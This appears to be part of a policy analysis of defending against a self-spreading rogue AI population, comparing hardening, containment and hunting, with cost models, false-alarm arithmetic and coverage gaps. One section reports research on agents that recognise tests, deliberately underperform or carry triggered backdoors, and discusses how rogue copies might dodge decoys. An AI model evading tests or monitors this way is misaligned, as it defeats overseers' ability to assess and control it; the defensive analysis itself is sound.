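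Criminals adapted when Microsoft hardened Office by restricting macros, which are small programs inside documents. They had long emailed documents with macros that installed malware once the reader allowed them to run. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet, and criminals turned to other kinds of attachment, including disk images, compressed archives and shortcut files. Some switched before the change took full effect because Microsoft had announced it in advance, whereas a pathogen can't adapt to a vaccine before doctors start giving it.

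The change closed one popular way in but left others open, so criminals could switch methods. That supports reducing the total number of weaknesses, as with the adaptive worm, over fixing one at a time. It also counts against the idea that hardening avoids an arms race. But the criminals' success with other methods didn't make macros dangerous again on the computers that blocked them, and building new kinds of attachment left criminals less time for other work. The protection lasted after they changed methods, whereas TrickBot's operators could simply replace the servers they had lost.

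### Malware that recognises a test

The longest-running contest is over malware that behaves differently when somebody is studying it. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. Early antivirus programs looked for known pieces of code, so from the 1980s malware writers disguised their code without changing what it did. Analysts responded by running suspicious programs in sandboxes and watching their behaviour. Malware writers then made programs that looked for signs of a sandbox and, if they found any, crashed, waited or acted like ordinary software. Analysts have since made their sandboxes more realistic and malware writers have improved their checks, without either side winning.

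This history supports the claim that detection encourages concealment, but much of the pressure to hide came from antivirus programs on owners' own computers and from laboratory sandboxes. A defender who gave up hunting would therefore still encourage copies to hide.

However, caution also reduces the number of victims malware can reach. Many company servers are now virtual machines (software imitations of a computer), which analysts also use as sandboxes, so malware that stays quiet on every virtual machine spares many real victims. In the illustrative case, a rogue copy that avoided half of all real hosts because they looked like traps would try one host a day instead of two, and its R would fall from 2 to 1. Defenders could exploit this by making real machines and decoys hard to tell apart. Caution would probably limit an AI agent less than it limits ordinary malware, since the agent could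 read the files and messages on a machine and judge whether real people used it.

Aonzo and colleagues apply this history to testing AI agents. They argue that an agent may come to behave differently under test if it works over many steps, can use tools to examine its surroundings, and faces some pressure to appear safe. It needn't be malicious or have any lasting goal. They cite evidence that some models contain internal signals that distinguish tests from real use, and that larger models are better at telling the two apart. Other studies they cite found models deliberately doing badly on particular tests, and showed that developers can train a model to behave well until a trigger appears.

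Their paper argues by analogy and reports no experiment of its own. The analogy seems sound on the narrow point that a test can influence the behaviour it is meant to measure. It is a weaker guide to how often this happens, because malware authors set out to deceive analysts, while most AI developers are trying to prevent deception. The paper cites studies done under controlled conditions and treats them as early evidence of a risk.

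Even a well-meaning developer can select for evasion by relying on one test. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an agent, ten of which would misbehave in real use, and two of those ten can recognise the test. The test catches the other eight. The share of bad versions falls from 10% to about 2%, a large improvement, but both remaining bad versions can recognise the test, so running it again would catch neither. The same would happen to defenders choosing among AI hunters.

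Aonzo and colleagues therefore recommend running the same tasks in several different environments and judging an agent by its worst result. They would let agents use realistic copies of services but hold any irreversible action for approval. They would also treat it as a warning sign if an agent tries to find out whether it is being tested. Developers should repeat the tests at unpredictable times after release, when an agent has less reason to expect them.

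## What each defence costs and what it leaves uncovered

A defence that works may still cost too much to use everywhere, and a rogue population can survive on the machines left unprotected. The cost of hardening rises with the number of machines, while the cost of pursuit rises with the number of copies and the area to search. A few large companies and their legitimate customers bear most of the cost of containment. Nobody has yet had to pay for a defence against a rogue population, so the evidence comes from surveys of ordinary patching, economic models of security spending, and calculations with invented prices.

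### How the costs grow

If keeping a machine hardened costs $50 a year, the owner of a million machines pays $50 million a year, whether there are 8,000 rogue copies in the world or none. AI can now write a patch cheaply, but somebody still has to test it and install it on every machine.

The cost recurs because new flaws keep appearing. "Systems secure on Monday are vulnerable by Wednesday," as Simonovich of Siemens Energy puts it in POWER. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, treat protection as an asset that loses value over time, like a machine that wears out. If H is the level of protection, z the yearly spending and ρ the share of its value that protection loses each year, then

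dH/dt = z − ρH.

To keep H steady, the owner has to spend ρH every year. If protection loses a fifth of its value annually, an owner with $10 million worth must spend $2 million a year to keep it at that level.

Most owners are falling behind on patching. Verizon's yearly study of security breaches tracks flaws that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43. In the first section's illustrative case, which starts with one rogue copy, those extra 11 days roughly triple the population, from about 25 copies to about 74.

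The organisations fixed a smaller share of their flaws because they had more to fix, not because they tried less. The median number of catalogued flaws that each had to deal with rose from 11 to 16 in a year, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, a typical organisation may have fixed the same number in both years. This rough calculation combines a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that organisations can't increase the number of flaws they fix in the short run. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that Verizon compared the situation to a treadmill speeding up. His company, Qualys, supplied over a billion of the repair records and has an interest in the gloomy reading because it sells software for managing such flaws, but the open-source backlog described earlier supports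 the same reading.

Hunters have to pay for both searching and removal. Suppose they inspect ten million machines at $1 each. The search costs $10 million however many copies there are, so each copy costs $10,000 to find if there are 1,000, and $1 million if only ten are left. If getting into a machine and removing a copy costs another $10,000, removing 100 copies costs $1 million and removing 8,000 costs $80 million. In the illustrative case, a month's delay multiplies the removal bill by about 20, while the cost of hardening stays the same.

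The PlugX operation avoided most of the search because the police had the malware's control server. It still took about 16 months from the discovery of that server to the end of the last American warrant. Over the roughly five months of removals, the FBI averaged around 30 machines a day. In the illustrative case, a population of only 300 rogue copies grows by 30 a day. The FBI did not have to outpace a growing population and could probably have worked faster, but hunters would need to work much faster than the FBI did to deal with thousands of copies.

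Containment burdens legitimate users even if no rogue copy ever appears. Suppose cloud companies require ten million customers to pass a ten-minute identity check that wrongly rejects one in 200. Customers would spend 1.7 million hours on the checks, and 50,000 honest ones would be turned away. Checking only the 200,000 customers who rent powerful GPUs would reduce this to about 33,000 hours and 1,000 wrong rejections. Narrow checks at a few chokepoints are therefore worthwhile against large models, but they do nothing about small ones that can run elsewhere.

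### How much protection is worth buying

The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, a company faces an attack that succeeds with probability v. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all, so the company expects to lose vL if it does nothing. If it spends z on extra security, the chance of success falls to S(z, v). The company's net benefit is

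[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

An organisation should keep spending on security until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar reduces the chance of a break-in by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of money reduces the chance to zero. For two broad families of functions relating spending to the chance of a break-in, they prove that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

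The reason is easiest to see in the family S = v^(αz+1), where α measures how effective the spending is. Let y be the expected loss that the first dollar prevents. The best spending, as a share of the total expected loss, works out as

(ln y) / y.

If y is below 1, the first dollar spent on protection saves less than a dollar, so the company should spend nothing. As y rises above 1, the share climbs to a peak of 1/e when y equals e (about 2.7). The share then falls because protection is effective enough that the company needs less of it.

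The other family includes S = v/(1 + αz). Suppose L is $400,000 and v is 50%, so the expected loss is $200,000, and spending $100,000 would halve v. The company does best by spending about $41,000, which lowers v to about 35% and brings its spending plus expected losses to a minimum of about $183,000. Spending the full $100,000 would cut expected losses by $100,000, leaving the company no better off than if it had spent nothing.

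This is a problem for hardening as a public defence. In the illustrative case, owners must more than halve v to make the rogue population shrink. If they each bought the amount of hardening that was best for them individually, R would fall only from 2 to about 1.4. The population would still grow, because none of them would have counted the break-ins that a copy on their machine would attempt elsewhere.

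Companies may also have good reason to neglect their weakest machines, because in the first family very vulnerable systems are expensive to improve. With a loss of $400,000 and a sample value of α, Gordon and Loeb find that a company should protect systems whose vulnerability v is between about 10% and 70%, and spend nothing on the rest. A rogue population would do best on the unprotected machines above 70%.

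The 37% figure depends on assumptions that fit rogue AI poorly. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company makes a single decision about a single threat, is indifferent to risk, and pays no fixed cost to get started. They explicitly exclude national assets and catastrophic losses, so their result is not a ceiling on what a country should spend to protect its water supply.

The limit does not always hold, even for ordinary companies. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all the original assumptions, yet the best level of spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition about smoothness, that level came close to 100%. His examples start from threats that a fixed sum can remove entirely. If a plant has 20 vulnerable pumps and replacing each one removes a twentieth of the risk, the last replacement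 is worth as much as the first, and the owner may reasonably replace them all.

The best amount to spend changes again when the attacker responds to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender facing a rational attacker may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. In the simpler contest that the economist Varian describes in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the attacker gives up if the defender's effort costs less than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake. If it costs more, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker continues. Cheap AI lowers the attacker's costs, so some owners who could once deter attackers may no longer be able to.

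Attacks also tend to come in clusters. In one simulation by Callegaro and colleagues, each attack directly triggered 0.6 more on average. Those triggered others in turn, so the long-run total was 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times what it would have been without triggering. Policies that raised spending just after an attack did significantly better than fixed ones. This gives defenders against rogue AI a reason to keep some money and staff in reserve.

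### When one owner's neglect endangers others

Varian compares shared security to the walls of a city, and distinguishes three cases:

- Total effort: the city's safety depends on the combined work of all the builders.
- Weakest link: attackers come over the lowest point, so only the height there matters.
- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

In the weakest-link case, no owner gains by making their system more secure than the least secure one. The owner with the least to gain from security, relative to its cost, therefore sets the level for everybody. Larger groups are less secure because they are more likely to include an owner with very little reason to invest in security.

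Identity checks at cloud companies are close to a weakest-link case, since a rogue copy needs only one company that will rent to it. Hunting is closer to a best-shot case, in which the strongest single effort determines everyone's protection. When one government removes a copy, that copy can no longer attack any country, so each government has a reason to leave the work to another. In Varian's model of such cases, the party with the most to gain per dollar spent ends up doing all the work.

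A contractor with remote access to a waterworks may have too little incentive to harden its computers, because most of the loss from a break-in would fall on the waterworks. Suppose hardening would cost the contractor $5,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%. A break-in would cost the contractor $10,000 and the waterworks $1 million. Hardening would save the contractor only $800 a year on average, so the contractor doesn't pay for it, even though it would save the waterworks $80,000 a year.

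Varian shows that making whoever causes a break-in pay for all the damage generally fails in the weakest-link case, where everyone has to make an effort, because a party that expects full compensation has less reason to be careful. He recommends a standard of due care instead, under which owners pay for the damage a break-in does to others only if they fell short of the standard. This also gives everyone a common level to aim for. The waterworks could get the same result by paying the $5,000 itself or by refusing to connect contractors who don't meet its standard. A due-care rule would be much harder to apply to the owner of an unbranded television box, so for household devices it would probably have to bind the manufacturer or the shop.

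*The Weakest Link Fallacy* argues that properly designed systems have spare strength, so they can survive the failure of one part, as an aeroplane can keep flying after losing an engine. This holds for a waterworks with a firewall, interlocks and a crew who can run the pumps by hand, where a break-in at the contractor need not stop the water. The argument is less reassuring about the spread of rogue copies, because a large enough group of neglected machines can sustain that spread by itself.

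### False alarms and automatic removal

Suppose defenders scan ten million workloads (programs or jobs running on computers), of which 100 are rogue copies. Their detector catches 99% of rogue copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate workloads. It would flag 99 rogue copies and about 10,000 legitimate workloads, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

| Rogue copies among 10 million workloads | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
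|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |

The detector's alarms are more likely to be correct as the population grows, so they are least reliable at the start, when removing copies would do the most good. Counting alarms wouldn't show whether a population existed either, because a hundred copies would raise the total only from about 10,000 to about 10,100, and it could easily change by that much through chance.

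If defenders deleted everything the detector flagged, they would destroy about 100 legitimate workloads for each rogue copy. At an average cost of $1,000 per mistake, that comes to about $100,000 per copy removed. A government might accept this price in an emergency, but some mistakes would be far worse than the average. Wrongly deleting a hospital's patient records, for example, could be disastrous. A rogue AI could also make legitimate programs look like copies of itself so that defenders' automatic systems delete them.

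Having people check each alarm first is slow. At half an hour per alarm, the 10,100 alarms would take about 5,050 hours, or more than 12 working days for a team of 50. In the illustrative case, copies the team had not yet reached would double in number at least twice in that time.

A second detector helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same accuracy, it would confirm 98 of the 99 copies and wrongly confirm only about ten of the 10,000 legitimate workloads, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the two detectors may well make the same mistakes, because legitimate AI work and rogue copies both involve large file transfers and heavy GPU use. If both detectors wrongly flag 1,000 legitimate AI jobs, only about 9% of the remaining alarms are real.

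Better detectors would therefore have to look for more than signs of AI. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list questions defenders will need to answer, including whether an agent is acting within its authorised limits, whether it is malicious, and who is responsible for it. They also recommend developing AI tools to sort and interpret alerts. These tools could reduce the half hour spent on each alert, but they could also mistakenly dismiss an alert caused by a real rogue copy.

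Automatic removal is much safer if the automatic step is reversible. Defenders could pause a suspicious workload, or cut its network connection, and leave deletion to a person. A paused copy can't make successors, so deciding whether to delete it is less urgent. If a pause costs $10 on average instead of $1,000, the 10,000 false alarms cost $100,000 instead of $10 million. As with isolating part of a network, owners would have to exempt systems that can't safely stop.

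### Which machines each defence reaches

These calculations assume that defenders can scan every workload, but defenders can't access much of the world's equipment. The table compares four places where a copy might run or do damage.

| | Hardening | Containment | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home devices | Depends on manufacturers' updates, which eventually stop | Internet providers can disconnect a suspicious device, but nobody tracks its chips | Hunters would need access to huge numbers of private machines |
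| Old industrial equipment | Patches may not exist, but interlocks and manual fallback still work | Firewalls and segmentation can shield it | A faulty removal could stop the plant |
| Private clusters of GPUs | Depends entirely on the owner | No cloud company is watching, though chip tracking might locate the hardware | Possible with a warrant, if something leads hunters there |
| Uncooperative states | Protects targets elsewhere, but not machines inside the country | Other countries can limit chip sales and block some traffic | May look like an attack by a foreign government |

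Containment can partly replace hardening for old industrial equipment. Simonovich argues that almost nobody can afford to upgrade everything, though he gives no figure for how much equipment will lose support. For machines that owners can't patch, he recommends firewalls, segmentation, and whitelisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs. Suppose a plant has 50 unsupported controllers that cost $20,000 each to replace. Replacing them all would cost $1 million, while a firewall in front of them would cost $30,000. The firewall won't help if an intruder is already behind it.

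Hardening can make up for the limits of pursuit abroad. Hunters may be unable to enter a server in an uncooperative country, but a waterworks elsewhere needs no one's permission to fix the flaw that a copy on that server would exploit. Pursuit can help where hardening has failed because an owner is unaware of the problem or indifferent to it. A hunter with a warrant can remove a copy from a neglected home computer that its owner would never have checked.

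Private clusters are harder to cover. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that open models running on private hardware could launch sophisticated attacks, and no model provider or cloud company could intervene. They point out that in April 2026 an open-weight model, GLM-5.1, outscored Claude 4.6 on a test of analysing software flaws, so these attacks could use capable models. If the cluster is also in an uncooperative state and its owner is careless or complicit, none of the three defences reaches the copy itself, and defenders can only protect the machines it attacks.

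The number of machines left with no defence depends on how much the gaps in the defences overlap. Suppose each of the three defences covers 60% of ten million machines. If the gaps fall at random, 6.4% of the machines, or 640,000, have no defence. If every defence misses the same machines, 40%, or four million, have none. The real figure is probably well above 640,000, because an owner who never installs patches is also unlikely to monitor outgoing connections or notice a hunter's warning. Money spent on getting any defence to neglected machines may therefore do more good than money spent on a third defence for well-kept ones.

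### What a hunt or a blockade leaves behind

Gaps in coverage also make it hard to say when a hunt is over. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that one copy survives. Hunters can inspect 80% of machines, and an inspection detects a copy 99% of the time when one is present. If they inspect all the machines they can and find nothing, the chance that a copy survives falls only to about 17%. Searching the same machines again barely changes this, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 20% they can't inspect. Hunters could reduce that risk only by gaining access to more machines or watching for signs that a hidden copy had become active.

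Copies that are contained but not removed keep running, so one may still escape. Suppose defenders have stopped 1,000 copies from reaching any new machine, and each copy has a one in 100,000 chance per day of finding a way out. The chance that at least one escapes within a year is about 97%. If defenders also remove all but ten, the chance falls to about 4%. A hunt can therefore be well worth doing even if it never finds the last copy.

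The daily chance of escape may also rise as blocked copies learn from their failures. Even if containment holds the population steady, copying continues and produces new variants. If 1,000 copies each last ten days and leave one successor, they make 36,500 new copies in a year. If one in 1,000 new copies is a variant that can get past a given barrier, that year produces about 36 of them.

### How to divide and order the spending

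Under the spread model, it is better to spend on several defences at once. Suppose $100 million is enough to halve any one of the three factors in R, with diminishing returns of the kind Gordon and Loeb assume. If R is 2, a government could bring it down to 1 by spending $100 million on hardening alone. It could also do so by spending about $26 million on each of hardening, containment and pursuit, or $78 million in total, because the first dollars spent on each defence reduce R the most.

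Fixed costs can reverse this. If a hunting programme needs $30 million for staff, tools and legal agreements before it removes any copies, the three-way split costs $108 million, while hardening and containment alone would cost about $83 million. A small budget therefore achieves more when spent on fewer defences, particularly while there is no rogue AI to hunt.

The main argument for hardening first is that it takes the longest and has other uses. Owners can't replace a plant's controllers in a week, and Vermeer found no reliable way to defeat a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide. According to the Center for Internet Security, exploiting software flaws became the most common way for intruders to break in, so better patching protects against human criminals even if no population of rogue AIs ever appears.

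Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a broader case for resilience. He expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, and notes that only one in five companies in a survey of AI users had mature rules for governing autonomous agents. Since accidents can spread between companies and countries, even those that use AI carefully would benefit from resilience. To illustrate the possible gain, Jackson supposes that AI accidents cost one country 5% less than another. If both gain $100 billion a year from AI, and accidents cost the less resilient country $95 billion, it keeps $5 billion. The more resilient country loses about $90 billion and keeps nearly twice as much. The example shows why small savings matter when accidents are expensive, though the 5% is an assumption, not an estimate of what resilience would achieve.

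Advocates of putting detection first can cite the patching figures. If a typical organisation can fix only about four of its 16 catalogued flaws, spending more on finding flaws will mostly add to the backlog. Detecting rogue copies can show which flaws to fix. If the copies are using five of the 16, fixing four at random would close one or two of those five, while an organisation that knew which five they were could close four. The advantage might not last, because an adaptive agent would switch to other flaws, but it could slow the copies' spread while owners catch up.

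Detection also affects how much governments should spend on other defences. Without it, they could spend billions on defending against rogue AIs that don't exist, or ignore ones that do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would share signs of hostile agents. But a warning is of little use to a system owner who has no patch, no backup and nobody to respond.

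The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because their most urgent measures differ in cost and lead time. Interlocks, replacement equipment and strong protection for model weights take years and have to start early. Decoys, longer-lasting logs and contacts between AI developers and potential victims are comparatively cheap, so there is little reason to wait for the hardening to finish before starting them. The harder choice is whether to spend a large budget on general patching or on monitoring. Where there are too few people to install fixes, as seems to be the case now, paying for more people is probably better than buying more scanners or alarms.

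If a rogue population appeared, the order would change. Defenders would first need to pause suspicious workloads and cut off the copies' access to computing power, since those steps take effect fastest. Owners could then remove copies from their own machines and fix the flaws that had let them in, to prevent reinfection. Hunters could concentrate on machines whose owners were unable or unwilling to act, with approval for each group of machines. This would keep the search area and the number of removals as small as possible. Funding for decoys and monitoring would have to continue after the last sighting, in case dormant copies remained.
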